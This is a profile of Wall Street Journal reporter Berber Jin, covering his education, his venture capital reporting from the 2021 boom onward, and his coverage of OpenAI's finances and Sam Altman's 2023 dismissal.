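# Berber Jin: education, career and reporting at the Wall Street Journal

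## Who is Berber Jin, and what did he do before the Wall Street Journal?

Berber Jin is a San Francisco journalist who covers startups and venture capital for the Wall Street Journal, which hired him in 2022. Many of the best-known AI companies are startups, so he often writes about them. Before joining the Journal, he spent about fifteen months at The Information, a subscription technology news site, where he covered the startup investment boom of 2021 and its end.

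### How startups raise money

Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in startups in exchange for shares. It comes in funding rounds, in which the company sells new shares. The first is usually a seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. Investors call the rounds shortly before a stock market listing "late-stage". Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, so investors mostly wait for an exit, which happens when another company buys the startup or when the startup holds an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. Many startups never reach an exit, so a fund depends on owning a large enough piece of the few that do.

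Each round also implies a value for the whole company, called its valuation, based on the price the new investors pay. If they invest I and the company is worth P including that money (the "post-money" valuation), they own I/P of the company.

In spring 2021, for example, Jin and his colleague Kate Clark reported in one of his first stories at The Information that Ramp, a two-year-old startup offering corporate cards and expense software, was close to finalising two funding rounds at almost the same time. In the first, investors led by the hedge fund D1 Capital Partners put in $65 million at a post-money valuation of $1.1 billion, for about 5.9% of the company. In the second, the payments company Stripe, which wanted a bigger stake, led a $50 million investment at a post-money valuation of $1.6 billion, for about 3.1%. Excluding the new $50 million, Ramp's valuation had risen 41%, from $1.1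 billion to $1.55 billion, with hardly any time for the business itself to change.

Investors paid $50 million for a small stake in Ramp, and the $1.6 billion valuation is what the whole company would be worth at the same price. The same caveat applies to every valuation below.

### Stanford, Bloomberg and Business Insider

Jin studied history and economics at Stanford University and worked at The Stanford Daily, a student newspaper. His staff biography at The Information gives his graduation year as 2020. The fullest account of his next jobs is in two hiring notices on Talking Biz News, a site that covers business journalism. He joined Business Insider in October 2020 as a fellow covering startups and venture capital. He also interned at Bloomberg News before The Information hired him, starting on 15 March 2021, to cover what Talking Biz News described as the "intersection of finance and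 technology". The later notice, *WSJ hires Jin to cover VC and startups* (Roush, 2022), is the source for the year 2021 and gives his first day at the Journal as 13 June 2022.

The sources differ slightly on his rank in his early jobs. The staff biography calls him a former "reporter" for both Business Insider and Bloomberg, but according to the notices he was a "fellow" at Business Insider and "interned" at Bloomberg. The notices are more specific and probably more accurate, though the first also calls him a Business Insider reporter before explaining two sentences later that he was a fellow.

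The Stanford Review, another student publication, lists four pieces under the name Berber Jin between February 2017 and May 2018. They cover minority students who supported Donald Trump, a campus rally against Islamophobia, the Stanford College Republicans and the university's student government. Antigone Xenopoulos co-wrote the piece on student government. The listing has no author biography to confirm that this is the same person, but it very likely is, because the name is uncommon and the dates fall within the undergraduate years of a 2020 graduate.

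### Reporting the boom

Jin joined The Information when startups could raise money unusually easily. According to an item in his archive there, venture investment in the United States reached $330 billion in 2021, double the previous record. His earliest pieces dealt with the speed of startup investment, including the Ramp story and a short data article headlined "Stripe-Like Valuation Jumps Are Becoming More Common".

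Later coverage supported Jin and Clark's scoop about Ramp. In early April 2021, Silicon Republic's *Stripe pumps funds into New York fintech outfit Ramp* (2021) reported that the company had raised $115 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. The amount matches the sum of the two rounds Jin and Clark had reported, and the valuation matches the higher of their two. Silicon Republic described a single round, so only the earlier story showed the rise from $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion, the most revealing detail about investors' mood.

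Jin and Clark also noted that hedge funds and other newcomers were taking stakes in early-stage companies, a change reflected in Ramp's backers. On 28 June 2021, Jin published a long piece on what this meant for Benchmark, an established firm whose early investments had included eBay, Twitter, Uber and Snap.

The article opens with a deal that Benchmark lost. In April 2020, Eric Vishria, a Benchmark partner, called Michael Grinich, the founder of the software startup WorkOS, and said he was interested in investing. Grinich already had an offer from Lachy Groom, a former Stripe product manager who had launched his first fund only the year before. Groom asked for around 15% of the shares. Benchmark, which usually wants at least 20%, would not match that, and Grinich went with Groom.

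The five percentage points at issue in the lost deal could be worth a lot of money. If WorkOS one day sold for $5 billion, a 20% stake would bring in $1 billion and a 15% stake $750 million, ignoring shares issued in later rounds. The difference is more than half of a Benchmark fund. Shen (2021) noted in her Fortune newsletter of the same day, *How will Benchmark change with this new era of venture capital?*, that the firm had just raised $425 million, the same amount as in 2013 and 2018, and had only five partners. A firm of that size makes few investments and needs a large stake in each. Its larger rival Andreessen Horowitz raised $9 billion for three new funds early in 2022, about 21 times as much, and a firm with that much money can accept smaller stakes in more companies.

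One lost deal is weak evidence that a strategy has stopped working, and Shen deferred judgment until the fund's returns are known. She did highlight a more important detail from Jin's reporting, that Benchmark had begun investing in some companies at the seed stage, earlier than usual, to keep getting its 20% stakes. Jin also discussed the story on an episode of his employer's podcast, The Information's *Benchmark's Dilemma*.

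By the autumn, investors were making offers to companies that had not asked for them. On 17 November 2021, Clark and Jin reported that OpenSea, the most popular marketplace for non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership, mostly for images), was receiving unsolicited investment offers that could raise its valuation roughly sixfold, to $10 billion or more.

### The SABEW award

This run of stories won Jin and Clark a prize from the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), a US association of business journalists. SABEW's *2021 Best in Business Awards Honorees* names the two of them for "Venture Capital Upheaval", which won The Information the small division of the Investing/Markets category. The society had received a record 1,277 entries from 194 news organisations. The prize was The Information's only outright win that year, and colleagues' work received five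 honourable mentions.

The judges praised a series of articles on "a seismic shift in the venture capital industry" and commended its sourcing in a business that is often highly secretive, according to SABEW's *2021 Best in Business Honorees*. They also thought the series had helped drive discussion in Silicon Valley and among regulators and politicians. They did not specify which discussions, so this claim is hard to check.

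The prize is sometimes credited to Jin alone. A copy of his Journal biography on the partner site Erem Business attributes it to "his coverage of the venture capital boom of 2021" and does not mention Clark. She was an equal partner in the entry, and her name is on many of that year's financing scoops, including the Ramp and OpenSea stories. The Journal has since hired her too, as Roush reported in *WSJ hires Bloomberg's Clark to cover startups and venture capital* (2025).

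### Reporting the end of it

Technology stocks fell sharply over the winter of 2021–22, and in early 2022 Jin reported on how this affected private companies. Tiger Global Management, a New York hedge fund that had become one of the most active startup investors, had told its own investors in a webinar that it would no longer focus on large, late-stage startups preparing to go public. Scott Shleifer, a partner, said it would turn to younger companies in Series A and B rounds. D1 Capital Partners, which had led Ramp's $65 million round a year earlier, and the smaller Octahedron Capital were also slowing down.

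Investors call such firms crossover funds because they hold both listed shares and stakes in private companies. Jin wrote that Shleifer gave no reason for the shift, but falling stock prices probably explain it. A fund that buys into a startup a year before its IPO is betting on what the shares will sell for when they are listed. When listed technology companies lose much of their value, that expected price falls too, and the fund can buy the listed companies cheaply instead. A Series A company is many years from an IPO, so current stock prices matter less to it. The oldest and most expensive startups were therefore the first to lose buyers.

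Jin based his account of the webinar on one person with direct knowledge of it, and his account of the slowdown at the other firms on three people. Tiger's later actions fit the report. Hedgeweek, drawing on Bloomberg, later reported that the firm was seeking about $2.2 billion for a new private investment fund, compared with $12.7 billion for its largest one at the peak. In a letter to investors, Tiger argued that its first ten such funds, each under $3 billion and with fewer than 50 investments, had done better than the giant ones. Benchmark had been making a similar case for staying small when Jin profiled it, although $2.2 billion is still five times the size of a Benchmark fund.

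Jin followed Gopuff, which delivers snacks and household goods within minutes, more closely than any other company as the market turned. His stories covered its plans for an IPO, rivals that copied its small local warehouses, and layoffs meant to save $40 million. In spring 2022 he described its decline in a long article. Gopuff had reached a $15 billion valuation and raised more than $2 billion since the start of the pandemic. Talks in autumn 2021 to raise up to $1 billion more fell through after some investors balked at how fast it spent cash. Two rounds of layoffs followed, and several executives who had come from larger technology companies left. Jin had access to a recording of a staff meeting at which an employee asked whether the two founders, both 29, were still fit to run the company. The head of engineering conceded that they might lack the experience, but then expressed confidence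 in them.

Gopuff's valuation stayed at $15 billion through all of this because a valuation changes only when someone sets a new price, and the investors who balked didn't set one. Jin and a colleague, Mahira Dayal, also reported that Gopuff had raised $1.5 billion in convertible debt, a loan that can turn into shares later. This lets a company raise money without yet deciding what a share is worth. An outdated valuation can hide serious problems, and for a while outsiders can learn of them only through reporting like this.

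In July 2022 Gopuff cut another 10% of its staff and closed 76 warehouses, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Delivery startup Gopuff cuts 10% of staff, closes warehouses to preserve cash* (2022). PYMNTS, in *Gopuff Raises $250 Million as Delivery Business Evolves*, cited a November 2025 Financial Times report of a funding round that valued Gopuff at $8.5 billion, 43% below its peak. Jin had reported in spring 2022 that Instacart, a larger grocery delivery company, had cut its own valuation by 38%, to $24 billion.

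Hopin, whose software ran online conferences, fell furthest. A short item of 26 April 2022 describes the company as struggling with slower growth after its chief executive, Johnny Boufarhat, had sold $195 million of his own shares during the boom. That money went to Boufarhat, not to the company. The item appears in Jin's archive without a printed byline, so his authorship is probable but not certain. *Virtual software flameout* (Axios, 2023) reports that Hopin, once valued at $7.8 billion, sold its events software for $15 million, with up to $50 million possible if the product met certain targets. What remained of the company was worth closer to $400 million.

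By contrast, Clark and Jin reported in early 2022 that Founders Fund, a venture capital firm, had led an investment that valued Ramp at $8 billion, five times its valuation the previous spring. The two sides had agreed to the deal in December. By the time it closed, other investors were cutting their offers to startups, sometimes after the founders had accepted, but Ramp's valuation did not appear to change. Investors were still funding a few companies they expected to keep growing fast, although money had become scarce for companies that spent it quickly.

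Jin's archive also has an item on Ramp's older rival Brex, which was about to start selling expense management software to depend less on corporate card fees. Ramp already sold such software. By September 2025, according to Fortune (2025), the two companies operated at a similar scale, but investors had last valued Brex at $12.3 billion, well below Ramp's valuation.

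## What has he covered at the Wall Street Journal, and how did AI companies enter his beat?

The Wall Street Journal hired Jin for the beat he already had at The Information. Roush announced the move on 23 May 2022, three weeks before Jin started. The most recent description of his job is an undated staff biography, *بيربر جين* (his name in Arabic), on the Journal's partner site Erem Business. According to the biography, which was online by April 2024, he wrote about startups and venture capital from the paper's San Francisco office. It gives no formal title and may be out of date, so his current title is unconfirmed.

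In December 2025 the Journal hired his former colleague Kate Clark as a technology reporter to cover venture capital and startups, which Jin also covered. Her hiring does not show that Jin had moved to AI full time, since a newspaper can put two reporters on one beat. No source reports a change in his assignment, and Roush does not mention him in the notice about Clark. Jin had been writing about AI companies since at least November 2023, when he worked on the Journal's coverage of Sam Altman's brief dismissal as chief executive of OpenAI.

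### From the slump to the AI boom

When Jin arrived at the Journal, the fall in startup funding was still spreading. Earlier in 2022 he had reported that Tiger Global was turning to younger companies. In July he reported that funding for early-stage startups was falling too. Their distance from the stock market had protected them only temporarily. A Series A investor counts on later investors paying more for the shares. If late-stage investors pull out, the startup has to make its money last longer and may have to sell its next shares cheaply, so the early investor offers less.

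In November 2022 Jin reported that Sequoia Capital, a leading Silicon Valley venture firm, had apologised to its own investors for backing FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that month. Sequoia had put about $214 million into FTX and wrote off all of it. Venture firms seldom apologise for a failed investment, since they expect to have many. But FTX's customers were also missing billions of dollars, which raised the question of how closely Sequoia had checked the company before investing. As with Tiger's webinar, Jin had to find out what a firm had told its investors, which is normally private.

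Two years later, money was plentiful again for AI companies. In November 2024 Jin reported that Perplexity, an AI search engine that answers questions in full sentences and links to its sources, planned to raise $500 million at a $9 billion valuation. If that valuation included the new money, the investors would own about 5.6% of the company. Ramp's investors had received a similar share, 5.9%, in the first of its two 2021 rounds, but for $65 million, so Perplexity was seeking nearly eight times as much. Apart from the larger sum and the fact that the startup sold AI, the story was much like the ones Jin had written about Ramp.

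### Why a startup reporter covers AI laboratories

AI laboratories raise money the way other startups do, partly from the same investors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the largest example. Unlike a listed company, it does not have to publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders learn about its finances from its own announcements or from reporters with sources among its staff and investors. Jin had used similar sources to cover Gopuff's troubles.

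But the sums are far larger. *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* (Olson, 2026) reports that by early April 2026 OpenAI had closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. That round was more than a third of the $330 billion that investors put into American startups in the boom year of 2021. Benchmark's entire $425 million fund would have bought about 0.05% of OpenAI at that price.

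OpenAI needs this much to pay for the computing power to build and run its models. Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives* that the company planned to spend as much as $600 billion on computing power by 2030. Spread evenly over the five years from 2026, that is $120 billion a year, so the $122 billion round would cover roughly one year. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or further sales of shares, including an IPO. OpenAI's revenue therefore matters a great deal to the companies that build its data centres and to anyone who might buy its shares.

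### The "code red"

In early December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in response to growing competition from Google. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that first on his list of fixes was an eight-week pause on side projects, including the video generator Sora. Altman was putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of long-range projects such as artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at almost any mental task. The Indian newspaper Mint carried the article on 10 December.

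A story Jin published the following April helps explain the hurry. OpenAI had aimed for ChatGPT to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and when Altman declared the code red, the company had about four weeks left. It missed the target and had reached only about 900 million by February, according to Estrada, who took the figure from a Journal report. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

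### The missed targets and OpenAI's reply

The story of 27 April 2026 is the clearest example of Jin's reporting on OpenAI's finances. *Sources* (2026), a listing on the technology news aggregator Techmeme, credits it to him alone. He reported that, besides missing the user target, OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets in 2026. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had told other leaders she was worried that OpenAI might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. Board members had begun to examine the data-centre deals more closely and had questioned Altman's efforts to secure even more computing power. Friar and other executives were trying to control costs, which at times put them at odds with Altman, according to the opening of the story as reposted in Climateer Investing's *WSJ Exclusive* (2026). Jin attributed the account to unnamed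 people familiar with the matter.

He also reported reasons for the shortfall. According to Bloomberg's summary of the story, *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), Anthropic, a rival AI laboratory, had gained ground among programmers and business customers, and OpenAI was struggling to retain subscribers. Google had also taken some of OpenAI's share of the consumer market. Olson had already described the same pressure from both rivals three weeks earlier.

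Friar's reported worry depends on how firmly OpenAI has promised to spend the money. Estrada wrote of a plan to spend up to $600 billion, but Semafor's *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (2026) described the same sum as commitments the company had made in 2025. A company can cut back a plan when sales disappoint, but it may still have to pay for computing capacity it has contracted to buy unless the supplier agrees to change the terms. A few weak months therefore matter more to OpenAI than they would to a software company with low fixed costs.

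OpenAI's Altman and Friar called the story "ridiculous" in a joint statement to Reuters and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", according to Chatly's *OpenAI Misses Revenue and User Targets as CFO Raises Concerns*. The quoted words are about the alleged disagreement between them, not the missed targets.

Friar discussed the targets in an interview on 30 April. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), she said that OpenAI was "beating our plan at the highest level", and that how it did so often changed between periods because a young business could not forecast every measure perfectly. She therefore did not want to claim that the company had "hit on absolutely everything". OpenAI declined to disclose its revenue.

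Friar came close to confirming that OpenAI had missed some of its targets, though she disagreed about how much they mattered. Without the revenue figures, outsiders cannot tell how large the shortfall was. The reported friction with Altman is harder to judge, because the claim comes from unnamed sources and both he and Friar have publicly denied it. Both accounts could be partly right. A finance chief may warn colleagues that the company could struggle to pay for its contracts and still agree that it should buy as much computing power as it can afford.

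Investors took the report seriously. Capital Brief's *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors* gives the losses during the next day's trading:

| Company or index | Fall | Connection to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 9.9% | Owns about 11% of it |
| Arm | 6.3% | Designs chips; majority-owned by SoftBank |
| Oracle | 3.4% | Supplies it with data-centre capacity |
| Nvidia | more than 3% | Makes the chips that AI data centres use most |
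| CoreWeave | 2.8% | Supplies it with data-centre capacity |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.3% | Index with many large technology companies |

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had the most to lose. Its stake was worth about $94 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, and days earlier it had been seeking to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. The falls in share prices show how many listed companies now depend on OpenAI's growth, but they aren't evidence that Jin's account was accurate, because traders had no more access to OpenAI's financial records than other outsiders.

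### The postponed IPO

The missed targets drew particular attention because OpenAI was thinking of going public. Companies listed in the United States must publish audited accounts, so investors would soon have been able to check OpenAI's growth themselves. In January 2026 the Journal had reported that OpenAI was aiming for an IPO in the fourth quarter and hoped to list before Anthropic. Nolan (2026) recounted in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* that OpenAI had begun informal talks with Wall Street banks. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's questions. No confirmed byline connects Jin to the January report, but in April he too wrote that an IPO could happen by the end of the year.

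The April story did not seem to slow the plan at first. On 20 May, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a confidential filing, which lets regulators review a company's documents before the public sees them. One person familiar with the plan said OpenAI could submit the filing within days and was aiming to list in the autumn. The company said only that it regularly evaluated "a range of strategic options" and was focused on execution.

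In September OpenAI ruled out an IPO in 2026. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company's stated reason was to prioritize safety as concern grew over the pace of AI development. Altman had by then backed a call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for AI companies to slow down. The delay therefore does not show that the money problems Jin described forced OpenAI to wait, although they may have contributed.

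OpenAI's latest attempt to raise money is better evidence that investors have become more cautious. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by 1 December the company had cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected, and had moved its expected IPO to the first half of 2027. The lower valuation would still be 47% above the one from the spring, if investors accept it.

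## Who does he report with, and has he said what he thinks about AI?

Jin has done much of his reporting with colleagues, though he wrote the April 2026 story about OpenAI's missed targets by himself. His main co-authors are Kate Clark, his reporting partner at The Information, and Deepa Seetharaman and Keach Hagey, who covered Sam Altman's dismissal with him at the Journal. Their stories quote many people's opinions about AI, but Jin has made no known public statement about how dangerous he thinks the technology is or how governments should regulate it.

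### Kate Clark

Clark was a senior reporter and deputy New York bureau chief at The Information, where she led venture capital coverage, according to Roush. Her joint stories with Jin were mostly about deals. In one of the earliest in his archive there, Clark, Jin and Josh Sisco reported that the investment firm Altimeter would lead a deal in Plaid, a financial technology startup, after Visa's planned purchase of it fell through.

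Clark later spent about a year on Bloomberg News's venture capital and startups team before joining the Journal in December 2025. Clark and Jin have no confirmed joint byline at the Journal.

### Seetharaman, Hagey and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Before reporting on OpenAI with Jin, Seetharaman investigated Facebook. SABEW honoured her and four other Journal reporters for The Facebook Files, a series based on the company's internal documents. The series won the large division of the Investigative category in the same year that Jin and Clark won their prize. Her current employer is unconfirmed. Hagey, a Journal reporter, published a biography of Altman in 2025. That December, she shared the byline on the Journal's "code red" article with Jin and Sam Schechner.

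OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin (2023) reconstructed the following weekend in *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Wild Ouster From OpenAI*, using interviews with more than a dozen insiders and people around the company. They published the story while Altman was still trying to get his job back. Journal reporters Corinne Ramey and Tom Dotan also contributed.

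The board had this power because OpenAI had an unusual structure in which a nonprofit controlled the business. The board's duty was to develop AI for humanity's benefit, even if investors lost everything. Three directors had left during the previous year, including Reid Hoffman, an early investor. Their departures gave more influence to academics and outsiders who were less loyal to Altman. Four of the remaining six directors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, voted him out.

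The story's main finding was that these directors no longer trusted Altman. People familiar with their thinking said the directors had lost trust in him gradually, without one decisive incident, and felt they had to double-check nearly everything he told them. Altman's growing list of outside AI ventures also made them uneasy, because it was unclear how those ventures might use OpenAI's technology. The Journal reported on his private investments again in 2024, but whether Jin contributed is unconfirmed.

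OpenAI's executives spent about 40 minutes on a video call pressing the board for examples of dishonesty by Altman. The directors refused, citing legal reasons. Later they reportedly said Altman had been so deft that they could not give a specific example. That detail came from people familiar with the executives, who wanted him back, so the directors might have described their position differently.

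Many people suspected that the real dispute was about AI safety, and the story gives some support to this. When executives warned that the company could collapse, Helen Toner, a director, replied that this "would actually be consistent with the mission". She had recently co-written a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude, and Altman had told her that the paper harmed OpenAI. He thought people too concerned with safety had taken over the board. But the story also reports that the board told staff its decision was "not about product safety or security".

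Altman returned as chief executive on Tuesday 21 November, after more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever, who had delivered the news of the dismissal, also signed it. Toner and another director who had fired Altman resigned.

The three reporters kept working on the story and had spoken to dozens of people by January 2024, when they discussed it in the last episode of *Artificial* (2024), The Wall Street Journal's podcast series about OpenAI. Seetharaman said Sutskever had given the board a list of about 20 incidents in which Altman had misled executives. A group of senior executives had separately complained that Altman set people against each other. Altman had also tried to get Toner removed, and had misrepresented another director's views in the process.

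These details make the dismissal look much less arbitrary than it did in November. But the reporters did not know exactly what was on Sutskever's list, and his lawyer said some accounts of his actions were inaccurate. OpenAI said its senior leaders had been unanimous in asking for Altman's return. That can be true even if some of them had complained about him earlier, since an executive may want the boss to behave better without wanting him fired.

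Hagey has covered the subject in the most depth. Her book draws on dozens of interviews with insiders and attributes Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI largely to power struggles, according to Al-Sibai in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*.

### Who found what

A shared byline does not show which reporter found a source or obtained a document, but the podcast gives some hints because each of the three tells a different part of the story. Seetharaman describes most of what happened between Altman and the board. Hagey explains that employees had a financial reason to support Altman. They had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at almost $90 billion, and his dismissal put the sale on hold.

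Jin covers Altman's earlier career and his standing among investors. At Y Combinator, which funds and advises new startups, many partners "felt like he was an absent leader" who put his own reputation ahead of the organisation's, and they pushed him out. Employees at Loopt, Altman's first startup, had told the board that he could not be trusted and had twice asked it, unsuccessfully, to fire him. Altman has said he does not recall complaints there beyond the annual review of the chief executive.

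Jin also explains why so many powerful people wanted Altman back. He calls Altman a "master connector within the valley" whose friendship creates opportunities in business, government and the media.

One would expect a startup reporter to know this, so Jin may well have reported those parts himself. But producers decide who speaks about what, and reporters on a team often explain their colleagues' findings. Hagey's part was about a share sale, which is closer to Jin's beat than to a biographer's.

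Among Jin's co-authors, Clark specialises in deals, Seetharaman has investigated how a large technology company behaved in private, and Hagey has studied Altman. The stories they wrote with Jin are accordingly about money, management and power, with little about how AI models work or how researchers try to make them safe.

### What Jin has said in interviews

When Jin talks about Altman in the podcast, he mostly reports other people's opinions. He says the Y Combinator partners found Altman absent and the Loopt employees distrusted him. The "master connector" remark is Jin's own assessment, but it is about Altman's influence, not AI.

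One remark near the end of the episode comes closer to an opinion about the technology. The host says that OpenAI was built partly on fear of the destruction AI could cause. Another voice replies, "That paranoia is baked into the whole industry", and adds that it explains the "weird" ways AI companies are structured. The speaker may be Jin, because an unofficial transcript gives this line the same speaker label as his. The label is not conclusive, however, since the transcript also uses it for recorded clips of Sutskever and Elon Musk.

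Even if Jin did say it, the remark would reveal little about his view of AI. "Paranoia" suggests that the speaker finds the fear excessive, but the point of the passage is that fear has shaped how these companies are run, and someone who thought AI extremely dangerous could agree with that.

Hagey is more direct in the same episode, giving a clear opinion on whether a nonprofit board can control an AI company. In a passage the transcript attributes to her, she says that once enormous sums are involved, no governance structure or set of principles will stop wealthy investors from getting what they want. Jin has said nothing comparable in any known interview.

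He was also the guest on *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Problem*, a Wall Street Journal podcast episode about Altman's memo ordering OpenAI to concentrate on ChatGPT. According to the episode description, he explains the memo and why the strategy "will come at a cost". That is a judgement about how OpenAI competes with Google, not a position on whether it should build more powerful AI or under what rules.

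Jin is not known to have taken a position on AI risk, safety or regulation in any panel, broadcast interview or public post. This is not surprising for a news reporter, since the Journal runs its opinion pages separately from its news coverage, and a reporter who campaigned for or against regulation would find it harder to get both sides to talk. His silence therefore doesn't mean that he has no opinion or is indifferent to the risks.

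### Reading a profile for its author's views

Without such statements, a reader might try to infer Jin's opinions from his articles, which is difficult. The Journal's 18 September 2025 profile of Dario Amodei illustrates the difficulty, but it cannot count as evidence about Jin because his byline on it is unconfirmed.

Amodei believes that AI could do immense harm and left OpenAI in 2020 over safety concerns, as Crouse (2025) recounts in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*. In June 2025 he called a federal plan to stop states from passing their own AI laws "too blunt". He had also proposed classified channels for AI companies and the government to discuss the risks of powerful systems.

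Amodei's disagreement with the Trump administration went beyond AI. Before the 2024 election, he called Trump a "feudal warlord" in a Facebook post that urged people to vote for Kamala Harris. He later stopped using the law firm Skadden Arps because it reached a settlement with Trump, according to the technology site Fudzilla. Yet Anthropic was working with the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, and Amodei told the Journal that the company's mission had nothing to do with being "woke" or opposing it.

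David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, considered Anthropic one of the "AI doomers" who were using regulation to slow progress. The Journal's sources said he also saw Anthropic's hiring of three former Biden administration officials as a sign that it would not support his agenda.

Fortune (2026) reported the following June that Sacks, who had left the post by then, had gone on to accuse Anthropic repeatedly of a "regulatory capture" strategy based on fear-mongering. Regulatory capture means companies bending the rules to their own advantage, for instance by supporting requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. The accusation is about Anthropic's motives, which don't determine whether the danger is real or whether a rule it proposes would mainly hurt its competitors.

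The Journal's own views are easy to confuse with those of the people it profiles and the outlets that summarize its articles. A listing of The Wall Street Journal's *A profile of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025) describes Amodei as a critic of the administration's plans for AI, "arguing its hands-off approach" could prove dangerous. The listing attributes this argument to Amodei, not to the Journal. Fudzilla's summary of the profile credits him with "scientific idealism and political grit", but that praise is Fudzilla's.

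Reporters can also express opinions, to some extent, through the subjects they choose and the points they stress. A long profile brings Amodei's warnings to a large audience. Its subheading presents the dispute as one about safety, describing a battle that "pits worries about safe development against a free-market approach". Sacks might have said that it was about a company seeking favourable rules.

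But the profile also presents Amodei as the face of "the historically liberal wing of Silicon Valley", which encourages readers to see his concerns as partisan, although he denies that they are. Editors also influence the choice of subject and often write the subheadings. The story was newsworthy whatever its writers believed, because Anthropic had just reached a valuation of $183 billion and its chief executive was openly at odds with the White House.

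The 2023 story about Altman's dismissal is better evidence because Jin's name is on it. It refers, without quoting anyone, to "the Pandora's box that artificial intelligence might represent", so the three reporters evidently considered the danger serious enough to mention themselves. But they wrote "might", and they were describing a question that already troubled the industry and world leaders. Any one of them, or an editor, could also have chosen the phrase.

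A consistent emphasis across many stories that Jin wrote alone would be better evidence of what he thinks about AI. The clearest example so far, his April 2026 report on OpenAI, is about revenue targets and computing contracts. Either a reporter who feared AI or one who thought the fears overblown could have written it.
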